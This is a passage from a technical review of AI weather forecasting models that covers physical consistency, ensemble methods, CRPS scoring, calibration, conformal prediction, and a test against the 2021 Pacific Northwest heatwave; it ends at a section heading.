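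The negative hydrostatic scores are harder to interpret. They mean that the forecasts were closer to ideal balance than ERA5 was, which Kasteleyn and colleagues read as a sign of smoothing. But they also note that most of ERA5's imbalance comes from data assimilation and interpolation between levels. A model that removes some of that imbalance hasn't necessarily lost any real weather.

The conservation results also show no clear divide between AI and physics-based models. GraphCast's total energy drifted by 0.002% a day relative to ERA5, less than the 0.010% in HRES. NeuralGCM's dry air mass barely changed, but the calculation used surface pressure from ERA5, so this result is weak evidence that the model itself conserves mass.

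### Realistic energy, doubtful transfers

Most of those models give one deterministic forecast. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that generate ensembles: GenCast, FourCastNet 3, ECMWF's AIFS-ENS and the ensemble version of NeuralGCM. The results, reported in September, compare 50 five-day forecasts per model with the IFS ensemble at the 500 hPa level, about 5.5 km up.

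The three purely data-driven models had largely overcome the blurring. Their energy fell with wavenumber $n$ at roughly the expected rate, $E(n) \sim n^{-3}$, as it did in the IFS ensemble. NeuralGCM followed this pattern only up to about wavenumber 70, or 570 km, and had too little energy at smaller scales.

A forecast can have a realistic amount of energy at each scale and still move energy between scales incorrectly. Large-scale air flow is nearly two-dimensional, and in such flows energy tends to pass from smaller patterns to larger ones. Chen and colleagues looked for this transfer by subtracting the starting energy spectrum from the spectrum after 108 hours. In the IFS ensemble, the small scales had lost energy. NeuralGCM showed a similar loss, though not at the right rate across scales. In GenCast and AIFS-ENS, the small scales had gained energy, and in FourCastNet 3 the change fluctuated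 around zero. The researchers suspect that the gain comes from the random noise GenCast and AIFS-ENS use to generate different forecasts, because it is uncorrelated from one grid point to the next.

This evidence is indirect. A change in energy at one scale can come from friction or storms as well as from transfers between scales, and all the forecasts started from a single date, the one Selz and Craig used. The study is also only a limited test of the butterfly effect. At wavenumber 100, the three data-driven models already had about as much spread as the IFS ensemble at the first forecast step, which left no room for rapid growth. NeuralGCM started with less than a tenth as much spread as the ensemble and never reached the ensemble's level.

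### Physical structure during extremes

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ExtremePhysBench*, applied this kind of testing to dangerous weather. Their November benchmark covers 820 events from 2022 to 2025: 314 of heat, 106 of cold, 275 of heavy precipitation and 125 tropical cyclones that reached land. They chose the events without looking at any forecasts, which gave 6,317 forecasts to score for each model. They then calculated up to 15 physical quantities per event, from a pool of 25, such as the transport of moisture into a rainstorm or the extra warmth in a cyclone's core. They did this once from the forecast and once from ERA5, and converted the typical difference $E$ into a score:

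$$q = 100\,e^{-(E/S)^2}$$

$S$ is a fixed tolerance for each quantity. A perfect match scores 100, and an error equal to the tolerance scores 37.

FengWu, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, had the highest overall score (46.0), followed by Aurora (42.6), GraphCast (42.4), Pangu-Weather (42.1), an earlier FourCastNet (38.0) and FourCastNet 3 (35.5). The US weather service's physics-based model, GFS, came last (26.8). The ranking varied with the type of event and the process. Aurora was best overall for tropical cyclones and reproduced the winds around their centres most closely, but GraphCast did better on the warmth of the core. In heavy precipitation, GraphCast best matched the amount of water vapour, while FengWu best matched its movement.

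These results don't show that AI models obey physics better than GFS does, because the AI models started from ERA5 and were scored against it, while GFS started from its own analysis. When Wang and colleagues scored GFS against its own analysis instead, its result rose to 30.3, still below the AI models. This rescoring doesn't remove the advantage of starting from ERA5. Bonavita had pointed out that ERA5 starting states can include observations from up to six hours later than those used in ECMWF's operational forecasts.

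The benchmark also scores forecasts on whether they put each structure in the right place, which is different from physical consistency. Tropical cyclones are the exception, because Wang and colleagues lined them up by their centres. A physically flawless heatwave 300 km off target would score badly. A sharp forecast is penalised twice for a misplaced feature, once where it was predicted and once where it occurred, so the scores may favour smoother forecasts. This may help to explain why FourCastNet 3, whose energy spectrum looked realistic in the September study, scored lowest among the AI models.

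Model rankings on the benchmark therefore resemble rankings by ordinary RMSE, with a correlation of 0.89 overall and 0.70 for tropical cyclones. The physical scores are most useful where the two measures disagree. For Tropical Cyclone Meari, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast had RMSEs within 10% of each other on all 15 variables compared, but their physical scores differed by 9.5 points. In one heat event, Aurora's RMSE was 26% higher than FourCastNet 3's, yet Aurora scored 59 on physical structure and FourCastNet 3 scored 46.

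### Is the missing butterfly a fault?

AI models could be accurate partly because they leave out some of the physics. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* and trace the omission to the training data. ERA5 leaves out the smallest motions and some variables, and AI models usually learn from snapshots 6 to 24 hours apart. A network trained on such data can learn the average effect of storm clouds on large weather systems without representing the clouds, and so avoid the rapid errors they would introduce.

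Their main experiment used Lorenz 96, a simple set of equations with 8 slow variables that represent large-scale weather and 256 fast ones that represent small-scale processes. They trained 12 networks with the same design and squared-error loss but different data. Some were trained on only the slow variables and others on all the variables, at long, medium or short time steps. The networks trained on the least detailed data forecast the slow variables well but showed no butterfly effect. In those trained on complete data, tiny errors grew rapidly, much as they do in the real equations, but forecast errors for the slow variables were about seven times larger. Since all the networks used the same loss, squared-error training alone can't explain the missing butterfly effect.

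The team also trained networks to predict earlier weather from later weather. This should be nearly impossible, because processes such as friction and the spreading of heat erase information, and reversing the equations makes small errors grow rapidly. Yet a network trained on ERA5 predicted the large-scale pattern at 500 hPa up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that it had learned a smoother system than the real atmosphere, one that loses less information.

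Hassanzadeh and colleagues also tested Pangu-Weather, a leading weather model made up of four networks that step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. With the 24-hour network, forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days and tiny errors grew slowly. With the 1-hour network, the errors grew rapidly, but forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days. This is weaker evidence than the Lorenz result. A one-day forecast takes 24 passes through the hourly network and one through the daily network, so the ordinary accumulation of errors could explain much of the lost skill. The hourly network also produced too much variation at the smallest scales, and its errors did not always grow fastest where it was raining. Hassanzadeh and colleagues call the growth "butterfly-like" and don't claim that it is the real butterfly effect. In Lorenz 96, networks without the fast variables generally lacked the effect even at the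 shortest time step, so the number of passes can't be the whole explanation.

Selz and Craig also suspect the training data, but Hassanzadeh and colleagues point specifically to its lack of fine detail. That is a better explanation than the data assimilation behind ERA5, which some researchers had blamed, because the butterfly effect was also missing from networks trained on a simulated climate that involved no assimilation.

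Hassanzadeh and colleagues regard the missing detail as an advantage for predicting large weather systems days ahead but a flaw for representing how the atmosphere works. That seems right for current forecasts. Selz and Craig cite an earlier estimate that the butterfly effect would start to dominate only if uncertainty in the starting state fell to about a tenth of today's level. Beucler and colleagues also describe smoothing as a trade-off, because it helps keep long rollouts stable.

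The fault matters more when researchers use an AI model to study the atmosphere itself. Adjusting GraphCast's starting state greatly reduced its ten-day errors in the experiment described earlier, but this doesn't show that better observations would help as much. If tiny errors grow too slowly in a model, removing them will look more valuable than it is. Users who need forecasts of rising air and rain also can't treat the missing physics as harmless, because both depend on the motions that Bonavita found too weak.

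### Building a physical law into the network

Developers can add physics in three main ways: build a law into the network so that the output must obey it, penalise violations during training, or combine the network with a conventional solver, as in NeuralGCM. Subramaniam, Durran and colleagues (2025) tried the first two in *Imposing the Fundamental Dynamical Constraint of Hydrostatic Balance*, using a small forecasting model with 8.5 million parameters and temperatures at six pressure levels.

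They began with the strict version. The network predicted the height $Z$ of each pressure level, and the hydrostatic equation supplied the moisture-adjusted temperature $T$ at each level above the lowest:

$$T_{\text{upper}} = \frac{2g\,(Z_{\text{upper}} - Z_{\text{lower}})}{R_d\,(\ln p_{\text{lower}} - \ln p_{\text{upper}})} - T_{\text{lower}}$$

Here $p$ is the pressure at each level, $g$ is gravity and $R_d$ is again the gas constant. Calculating the temperatures this way failed because each one depends on the one below, so an error of +1°C at one level becomes −1°C at the next, on top of any new error. The formula is also inaccurate when the levels are far apart. Even ERA5, at its full vertical resolution, departs from it by around 0.2°C near the ground.

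The second version allowed some imbalance. Subramaniam and colleagues first trained the model normally on ERA5, then fine-tuned it with an extra penalty on the mismatch $r$ between a layer's predicted temperature and the temperature its thickness implies:

$$f(r) = \frac{(r/\alpha)^2}{1 + e^{\,1-(r/\alpha)^2}}$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the tolerance for each layer. A mismatch of $0.5\alpha$ adds only 0.08 to the penalty, while a mismatch of $3\alpha$ adds almost 9. The researchers based $\alpha$ on the imbalances already present in ERA5. Their strictest setting heavily penalised the larger half of these imbalances, and their most lenient setting heavily penalised only the largest 5%.

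The tests used twice-weekly forecasts from 2017 and 2018. From about day seven, the constrained versions predicted the heights of pressure levels clearly better than the original, and stricter settings generally did better. At the 850 hPa level, about 1.5 km up, the strictest version took roughly a day longer to reach an average error of 60 metres. Wind forecasts improved less, and temperature and humidity forecasts at that level hardly changed. In a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Irma, the constraint removed a patch of strong wind that the pressure pattern couldn't support, although both versions still put the storm too far north-east.

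The main drawback of fine-tuning was that it reduced accuracy over a single step, increasing the errors in height at 250 and 500 hPa. The strictest setting increased these errors the most but gave the best long forecasts, so a developer choosing between versions by their one-step training scores would have picked the wrong one for long forecasts. Subramaniam and colleagues suggest that the size of an early error matters less than whether it pushes the atmosphere out of balance.

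The constrained model may also have become too balanced. Its imbalance in the two lowest layers fell from about 0.7°C to less than 0.05°C within days, well below the level in ERA5. This would count as a departure from the reference on the PhysMetrics.Weather test. The experiment used a small, coarse model, so it doesn't show that Aurora or GraphCast would gain a day from the same penalty.

*Learning more physically realistic dynamics in machine-learning based weather forecasting* (2025) constrained a network's compressed representation of the atmosphere, which helped keep geostrophic balance steadier over 30-day forecasts than in a comparison model. NeuralGCM's built-in solver gives it the most consistent results in PhysMetrics.Weather, but Kasteleyn and colleagues estimate that training it takes about six times the resources needed for GraphCast or Pangu-Weather.

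None of these methods has yet restored the butterfly effect. A balance constraint can make a model's variables consistent with one another, but it can't supply the small, fast motions missing from the training data. Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest representing those motions through randomness and a memory of earlier states, but they haven't yet shown that this works in a weather model.

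## How do the models express uncertainty, and what do they leave out?

Suppose a storm is heading towards an island. There is a 30% chance that it will hit and bring winds of 40 metres per second (m/s), and a 70% chance that it will miss and leave winds of 10 m/s. A deterministic model has to forecast one wind speed. If its developers trained it to minimise squared error, as they did with most early AI weather models, its best forecast is the number $c$ that minimises

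$$E[(Y-c)^2] = \mathrm{Var}(Y) + (E[Y]-c)^2$$

Here $Y$ is the wind that occurs, and $E$ is the average over possible outcomes. The variance of those outcomes, $\mathrm{Var}(Y)$, doesn't depend on the forecast, so the error is smallest when $c = E[Y]$. This value is the conditional mean, the average of the outcomes still possible given the information available at the start.

For the island, the conditional mean is 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 10 = 19 m/s. Its expected squared error is 189, compared with 270 for a forecast of 10 m/s and 630 for a forecast of 40 m/s. So 19 m/s is the best single forecast by this measure, even though it never occurs. Beucler and colleagues note that training on absolute error would instead give the median, which here is 10 m/s, the wind speed without the storm.

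The same thing happens on a map. When a storm could end up in several places, the average over all of them is a broad area of moderate wind with no clear centre. The range of possible positions widens with lead time, so the forecast gets blurrier. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) shows this for Typhoon Hagibis, which hit Japan in October 2019. The deterministic GraphCast map looked much like the average of 50 GenCast forecasts. Both were blurry, especially 15 days ahead, while the individual GenCast forecasts stayed sharp.

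Averaging also distorts quantities calculated from several variables. If a 10 m/s wind is equally likely to blow from the west or the east, the average eastward wind is zero, and so is the wind speed calculated from it. Price and colleagues found that this kind of averaging made GraphCast's wind speeds far too low.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that comparing a deterministic AI model with HRES isn't like for like. The AI model estimates an average, whereas HRES gives one physically possible course of the weather, so it can overshoot or miss an extreme. A weak forecast of an extreme event is therefore not enough to show that the AI model has failed to learn about extremes.

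The forecast of 19 m/s doesn't give the islanders the 30% chance of damage, which they still need to decide whether to prepare. A standard rule is to prepare whenever the probability of damage exceeds the cost of preparing divided by the loss it would prevent. If boarding up the windows costs a tenth of the damage it would prevent, a 30% chance is reason enough to do it.

### Scoring a whole distribution

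To train or test a model that forecasts probabilities, developers need a score for the whole distribution. The usual one is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(z)-\mathbf{1}[z\ge y]\bigr)^2\,dz$$

Here $F(z)$ is the forecast probability of a value no higher than $z$, and $y$ is the outcome. The bracketed indicator is 0 when $z$ is below $y$ and 1 otherwise. The score measures the gap between $F$ and the indicator, so lower is better, and it has the same units as the forecast.

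If a forecaster gives the island's true probabilities, $F$ is 0.7 between 10 and 40 m/s. The score is 30 × 0.3² = 2.7 m/s if the storm misses and 30 × 0.7² = 14.7 m/s if it hits, so the expected score is 6.3 m/s. For a single-value forecast, CRPS reduces to the absolute error, so the 19 m/s forecast has an expected score of 12.6 m/s. On average, every other forecast scores worse than the true distribution, which statisticians call strict propriety.

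An ensemble gives a set of values $x_1, \ldots, x_M$ rather than a curve. For these, developers often use the "fair" CRPS, which corrects for the bias that comes from having few members:

$$\mathrm{fCRPS}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j}|x_j-y|-\frac{1}{2M(M-1)}\sum_{j,k}|x_j-x_k|$$

The first term is the average distance from the members to the outcome. The second rewards distance between members, so a model can't score well by making them all identical when the outcome is uncertain.

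Two ensemble members are enough for training. The fair score is then zero if the outcome falls between them, and otherwise it is the distance from the outcome to the nearer member. A single pair can get a perfect score even if its members are very far apart, but widely scattered members score poorly over many forecasts because both often land far from the outcome on the same side.

The fair score still has a flaw, because if every ensemble member but one matches the outcome exactly, the last one can take any value without changing the score. *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) fixes this by mixing 95% of the fair score with 5% of the ordinary one.

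### Ways to make an ensemble

The traditional way to estimate forecast uncertainty is to run the same model from slightly different starting states. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble does this, and also varies the model itself at random. With a deterministic AI model, the method needs no new training, and each ensemble member takes one ordinary run. But Price and colleagues had to add extra noise to GraphCast's starting states to improve the spread, and the ensemble was still consistently overconfident. It had a better CRPS than ECMWF's ensemble on only 27% of targets. Chen and colleagues, in their study of energy transfer in AI ensembles, cite a similar result for Pangu-Weather, which had too little spread with three kinds of starting noise.

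Developers can also train several networks from different random starting parameters and run them all. This multiplies the computation needed for training, and Lang and colleagues report that ensembles of networks trained on squared error tend to have too little spread. In the island example, ten networks trained this way would all forecast about 19 m/s, so the ensemble would not show the storm.

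A variant that needs less compute perturbs the parameters of a single trained network. *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026) recommends it when the model can't be retrained, because it needs no further training and the spread of its forecasts still grows with lead time.

GenCast instead generates possible weather with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. For each 12-hour step, the model receives the two latest weather states and a field of random noise. It repeatedly refines the noise into a plausible change in the weather, then adds that change to the current state. Different noise gives a different forecast. On the island, a perfect model of this kind would produce a 40 m/s storm in about 15 of 50 forecasts and a 10 m/s breeze in the rest.

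Price and colleagues trained GenCast on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2018 and tested it on 2019, varying its starting states. GenCast had a significantly better continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) than the IFS ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of variable, height and lead time. Each system was scored against its own analysis.

FGN, which Google DeepMind offers as WeatherNext 2, avoids the repeated refinement. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model draws 32 random numbers at each six-hour step and feeds them into layers that rescale the network's activations, so each draw in effect changes the network slightly. The model learns how these changes should affect the forecast by training on the fair CRPS. Alet and colleagues trained four such networks, each with about 180 million parameters, and took an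 equal number of ensemble members from each. FGN had a better CRPS than GenCast on 99.9% of targets, by 6.5% on average, when both were scored on 2023 against HRES-fc0, the starting states of the HRES forecasts.

AIFS-CRPS, from ECMWF, also trains on a form of CRPS, but it draws separate noise for every point of its internal grid. Its members start from the perturbed states that ECMWF prepares for its physics-based ensemble. Between February and September 2024, it scored 5–20% better than that ensemble on most upper-air variables, though often worse in the stratosphere.

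| Method | What differs between members | How the model makes a member | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed GraphCast | Starting state | One ordinary run | No new training |
| Several squared-error networks | Trained parameters | One run of one network | One full training per network |
| GenCast | Noise, plus starting state in the 2019 tests | Repeated refinement at each 12-hour step | About 8 minutes per 15-day forecast on one Google TPU v5 |
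| FGN | 32 random numbers per step, and the choice of network | One pass per 6-hour step | Just under 1 minute per 15-day forecast on one TPU v5p; about 490 chip-days to train each network |
| AIFS-CRPS (0.25° version) | Noise at each grid point, and starting state | One pass per 6-hour step | About 4 minutes per 15-day forecast on one Nvidia A100; about 7 days of training on 128 H100s |

The models ran on different chips, so their times are only roughly comparable. Alet and colleagues report that FGN is eight times as fast as GenCast. The computing power needed for training is also falling. In *Sonny-ENS*, Cheon (2026) trained an ensemble model on a single server, and the model had a lower CRPS than the IFS ensemble on 96% of 570 targets in 2022.

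CRPS training scores each place and variable separately, so a model could forecast the right probability of rain in every town of a river basin and still misjudge the chance that it rains in all of them at once. Diffusion mostly avoids this problem. Although FGN was trained with CRPS, it beat GenCast by 8.7% on average when Alet and colleagues scored averages over areas from 120 to 3,828 km wide. They suspect that having only 32 random numbers to control 87 million output values forces the model to vary the weather in coherent patterns. The same constraint may cause faint honeycomb patterns in some humidity maps. One of their training runs produced unstable forecasts, and they had to replace that network.

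### Do the stated probabilities match events?

A forecast system is calibrated if events that it gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Meteorologists often check this indirectly, by comparing an ensemble's spread with its error:

$$\text{spread–skill ratio}=\frac{\sqrt{\text{average variance of the members}}}{\text{RMSE of the ensemble mean}}$$

A calibrated ensemble has a ratio of about 1, after a small correction for its size. A lower ratio means the members are too close together and the forecast is overconfident.

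The rank histogram is a more detailed check. When nine ensemble members are sorted from lowest to highest, the outcome can fall into ten positions, from below them all to above them all. In a calibrated ensemble each position is equally likely, so the histogram is flat. A U shape means the outcome falls outside the ensemble too often, and a hump in the middle means the spread is too large.

Both checks can miss problems. An ensemble with too much spread on calm days and too little on stormy ones can have an overall ratio of 1. *Xaurora* therefore groups grid points by their forecast spread and compares spread with error in each group. Using an analysis as the reference for verification, as is usual, also favours overconfidence at short lead times. Price and colleagues point out that at a lead time near zero, an ensemble would score best if every member equalled the analysis, even though the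 analysis is uncertain.

In their developers' own tests, the models were mostly well calibrated. GenCast's spread–skill ratios were usually close to 1 against ERA5, with flat rank histograms. FGN's ratios were close to 1 at all lead times against HRES-fc0, while GenCast's were slightly worse in the first five to seven days. AIFS-CRPS had too much spread for some variables outside the tropics, most visibly the height of the 500 hPa level. Lang and colleagues think this is because ECMWF's starting perturbations are too large for a model with smaller errors than the physics-based one.

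Wessel and colleagues tested near-surface temperature over land in 2022, against HRES-fc0. They found both FGN and the operational version of GenCast well calibrated, though GenCast's most uncertain forecasts had slightly too little spread. The IFS ensemble was clearly overconfident, with a ratio of 0.65–0.7 at short lead times that rose to about 0.88 after five days. These results cover only one variable, which physics-based ensembles are known to handle poorly without correction.

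*Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (Asch, Rossellini and colleagues, 2026) measured coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside a stated range. In five-day forecasts of temperature and precipitation for 2022–2024, the ranges that should contain the outcome 90% of the time were mostly too narrow for GenCast, NeuralGCM and AIFS-ENS (the operational relative of AIFS-CRPS). The errors varied by region, and GenCast's temperature ranges were particularly poor over the Andes and India. Part of the shortfall for AIFS-ENS may come from the reference data, because ECMWF fine-tuned the model on operational analyses, while Asch and colleagues scored its forecasts against ERA5.

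They also found lower coverage on extreme days, when the outcome exceeded the 95th percentile for the place and date. This is weaker evidence of miscalibration than it looks. In a stable climate, a forecaster who gives the historical distribution every day is perfectly calibrated, but their 90% range, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, never contains the outcome on those extreme days. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues warn about the same selection effect in other scores in *Beyond the record* (2026).

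Wessel and colleagues compared the number of times each model predicted that fixed thresholds would be exceeded with the number of times they were exceeded, over all days. For FGN, the two numbers nearly matched at every threshold, including for record-breaking heat. The IFS ensemble predicted too few exceedances.

Tropical cyclones are harder for the models. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that FGN and operational GenCast located the 2025 storms better than the IFS ensemble, but both models' rank histograms still showed calibration errors, and the peak winds they forecast were usually too weak. A good global ratio doesn't guarantee that the spread is right for a particular kind of event.

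### Does CRPS training breed overconfidence?

*Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani, 2025) supports critics of CRPS training. It proves that CRPS penalises a forecast that is too wide by some factor more than one that is too narrow by the same factor. Suppose tomorrow's temperature follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1°C. A forecast with the correct centre and spread has an expected CRPS of 0.564°C. Halving the spread raises this to 0.610°C, and doubling the spread raises it to 0.656°C, an increase twice as large.

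The true distribution still has the best score, so training doesn't push a model that can learn it toward overconfidence. The asymmetry matters when a model can't learn the true distribution, because it then affects which kind of error training favors. It can also affect which of several imperfect models a developer picks.

Evidence from weather models is mixed on whether training on CRPS makes a model overconfident. *U-Cast* (2026) reports that its CRPS-tuned model was overconfident about pressure and surface wind at short to medium lead times. In the same comparison, GenCast and ArchesWeatherGen, which aren't trained on CRPS, had some of the best spreads. But FGN was well calibrated on land temperature, and AIFS-CRPS had too much spread in several cases. In *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026), one version of an emulator trained on an ensemble score had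 a spread-skill ratio within 4% of 1 from day three. A version with a six-hour step reached 1.15 for 500 hPa height.

Overconfidence is therefore a risk to test for in each model rather than a predictable result of CRPS training. The models also differ in noise, size and starting states, and none of these studies changed only the training score.

### Correcting forecasts afterwards

At most weather services, the raw ensemble output is not the final forecast. The services first use past forecasts and outcomes to correct it, a step called statistical post-processing. A widely used method, ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), replaces the ensemble with a bell curve:

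$$Y \sim \mathcal{N}\bigl(a+b\,m+\text{seasonal terms},\;\gamma+\delta s^2\bigr)$$

Here $m$ and $s^2$ are the ensemble's mean and variance. The other values come from past forecasts at the same place and lead time. If those forecasts were usually 1°C too warm and had half the spread they should have had, the fitted curve would be centred 1°C below the ensemble mean and have twice the ensemble's standard deviation.

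Wessel and colleagues fitted EMOS, a statistical correction, to IFS forecasts from 2018 and 2019 and applied it to forecasts from 2022. It improved the CRPS for land temperature at three days by 14%. Operational GenCast beat the uncorrected IFS ensemble by 17%, and FGN beat it by 25%, so the correction closed much of the gap but not all of it.

Services can correct AI ensembles in the same way. *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (2026) applies EMOS separately to AIFS-CRPS and the UK Met Office's physics-based ensemble before combining them. It also tests a further correction after blending, because a mixture of two calibrated forecasts isn't necessarily calibrated.

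Unlike EMOS, conformal prediction doesn't assume a particular shape for the distribution. In its simplest form, a forecaster collects past errors and uses them to set the width of a range around each new forecast. With 99 past errors sorted from smallest to largest, the 90th gives a range that should contain the next outcome at least 90% of the time. The guarantee holds for any model, although a bad one will have wide ranges.

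The method assumes that the errors are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order wouldn't change their joint probabilities. The next error is then equally likely to take any rank among the earlier ones. Weather forecasts violate this assumption because winter errors differ from summer errors, a bad forecast today makes a bad one tomorrow more likely, and a warming climate gradually makes old errors less representative. Aurora's temperature errors, described earlier, were larger in years further from its historical reference, and this kind of drift could make a fixed range too narrow.

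Asch and colleagues used an online version that keeps adjusting. It starts from the ensemble's own range and adds padding $c_t$ at both ends. Once the outcome of a forecast with lead time $\tau$ is known, the padding changes:

$$c_{t+\tau}=c_{t+\tau-1}+\eta\,(\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha)$$

Here $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 otherwise, $\alpha$ is the intended miss rate, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. For a 90% range, a miss widens the padding by $0.9\eta$ and a success narrows it by $0.1\eta$, so nine successes cancel one miss. If the padding stays within bounds, the long-run miss rate must approach 10%, whether or not the errors are exchangeable. In the experiments, Asch and colleagues adjusted the forecast percentiles instead of the width in degrees or millimetres, so that one step size could work in every climate.

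Average coverage came within one percentage point of the target within days, and the forecasts were more reliable than with EMOS. The CRPS hardly changed, which suggests that the method did not meet its long-run target by giving ranges that were far too wide on most days and far too narrow on the rest. The guarantee does not apply to extremes, though, and coverage on extreme days improved but did not reach the target, especially for precipitation.

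It also doesn't cover what happens across a whole map on one day. In *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Weather Forecasting*, Mariya (2026) tested eight ways of setting temperature ranges on a coarse global grid of 2,048 cells, using a small neural network and HRES. With ranges set separately for each cell, average coverage in 2019–2021 was close to 90%, with no clear drift. But the daily share of cells covered had roughly 3 to 10 times the variance it would have if the cells were independent. Misses also tended to persist from one day to the next.

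Most of this excess came from days when errors were large across much of the globe. Mariya tried to predict those days from the season and recent errors, which improved the score for the ranges by at most 0.6%. Correct average coverage may be enough for a farmer with one field, but an electricity company with wind farms across a continent could have many of its forecasts fail on the same day.

### Chance in the weather and ignorance in the model

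Some uncertainty, called aleatoric, comes from chance. A model that represents the atmosphere on a 25 km grid can't predict exactly where each thunderstorm will form, so several outcomes are possible even if the model is as good as it can be. Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance about the right model, because the training data are limited and training is imperfect. More data or better training could reduce it.

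FGN represents them separately. The 32 random numbers stand for chance, and the differences between its four networks stand for ignorance. If $M$ is the choice of network, the total variance splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=E_M[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid M)]+\mathrm{Var}_M(E[Y\mid M])$$

Suppose the four networks forecast average temperatures of 20, 21, 21 and 22°C, each with a standard deviation of 2°C. Chance contributes a variance of 4, and disagreement between the networks contributes 0.5. The total is 4.5, so most of the forecast uncertainty comes from chance as these networks represent it. Adding more networks would improve the estimate of the disagreement without making the weather more predictable.

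Alet and colleagues describe their four networks as only an informal approximation to the full range of models that would fit the data. *Resolving sources of uncertainty in AI weather forecasting* (2025) instead learns a distribution over the network's parameters. It represents chance by making random changes to the weather state, and the size of these changes depends on the conditions.

Uncertainty about the starting state blurs the line between ignorance and chance, because it is ignorance about today's weather that a model may learn to treat as chance. Lang and colleagues train AIFS-CRPS from a single ERA5 state without perturbations, so the model may learn to use its noise to compensate for errors in that state. In operation, it also receives perturbed starting states, so the ensemble could count some of the same uncertainty twice. They suggest including the perturbations in training.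 *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) instead tries to separate observation uncertainty from model uncertainty in a system that forecasts directly from observations. Its rank histograms are close to flat.

Uncertainty due to chance and uncertainty due to the model call for different responses. A forecaster facing chance can only give probabilities, while large disagreement between networks suggests that the model needs more data or that its forecast should be checked against another source. The National Academies' *Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery and Innovation* (2025) recommends documenting both kinds of uncertainty before anyone deploys a scientific foundation model, but a single spread–skill ratio doesn't separate them.

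### What the spread leaves out

Training several networks doesn't reveal errors in their shared training data. ERA5 underestimates the strongest winds in tropical cyclones, so four networks trained on it could agree closely on a storm that is too weak, and a rank histogram calculated against ERA5 could still be flat. Chalumeau and colleagues found that FGN and operational GenCast had cyclone intensities close to ERA5's even after fine-tuning on HRES-fc0, which has stronger winds.

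The effect also appears in ordinary scores. For heat extremes in 2020, Wessel and colleagues found that a GenCast trained only on ERA5 clearly beat the IFS ensemble when they scored both against ERA5, but came last when they used HRES-fc0 instead. Its ensemble represented the range of values likely to appear in ERA5, which isn't quite the same as the range of likely weather. Checking against weather stations reduces this problem but can't reveal errors where there are no stations.

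The models' uncertainty estimates may also be unreliable in unfamiliar conditions. When a model learns to predict a range of outcomes, that range reflects how much outcomes varied in the training data. Networks with the same design and training data may also extrapolate in the same way, so they could agree closely even when all of them are wrong. Close agreement in an unprecedented heatwave is therefore weak evidence that the forecast is right, although large disagreement is still a useful warning. Online conformal prediction doesn't solve this, because it widens its ranges only after forecasts have started to miss.

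Future emissions hardly matter to a 15-day forecast, but they become a major source of uncertainty over decades. The climate of 2070 depends on how much carbon dioxide people release, and a model can't learn the probability of each emissions path from historical data. Climate scientists therefore choose emissions scenarios and run separate simulations for each. The spread of results within one scenario doesn't include the uncertainty about which scenario the world will follow.

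An emulator's spread may also leave out errors in the forced response, the climate change that emissions cause. Beucler and colleagues consider it infeasible to learn this response from observations alone, because the record doesn't contain many of the conditions that matter. An emulator can have a well-calibrated spread for the weather of 2020 and still simulate the wrong amount of warming when users double the carbon dioxide.

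## Do AI models fail when weather records are broken?

In late June 2021, a heatwave in the Pacific Northwest pushed the temperature to 49.6°C, beating Canada's all-time record by 4.6°C. More than 1,400 people died. Researchers later tested the event on AI models trained on data from earlier decades, when no such heat had occurred in the region. The heatwave therefore looked like a good test of whether these models can forecast weather beyond their training data.

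In *Validating Deep-Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events*, Pasche, Wider and colleagues (2024) compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet with HRES. They scored the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against its own starting states (HRES-fc0). Over the region as a whole, HRES had smaller temperature errors than the AI models at lead times up to 6.5 days, although the AI models did better there in the more ordinary summer of 2022. Beyond a week, every model's errors were much larger than in 2022, up to about three times as large for the AI models and twice as large for HRES.

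At the grid points nearest Vancouver, Seattle and Portland, though, no model was clearly best. FourCastNet did worst, and the other three models had similar errors. HRES had larger errors than GraphCast and Pangu-Weather when the heat eased in early July. In a second case, the North American winter storm of February 2021, the AI models forecast the combination of cold and wind substantially better than HRES. In a third, the humid heatwave of April 2023 in South Asia, the AI models underestimated the highest danger levels over Bangladesh and lacked some of the variables needed to assess the health risk properly.

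A heatwave covers many grid points, but they share one weather pattern, so it is closer to one test than to thousands. Researchers could also pick cases that favor either kind of model. *Extreme Weather Bench* (McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues, 2026) is meant to prevent this by giving everyone the same list of events from 2020 to 2024. It checks heatwave forecasts against hourly station readings where enough stations exist. It also includes marginal events, because a model that always forecasts disaster would score well if the list contained nothing else.

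### A quarter of a million broken records

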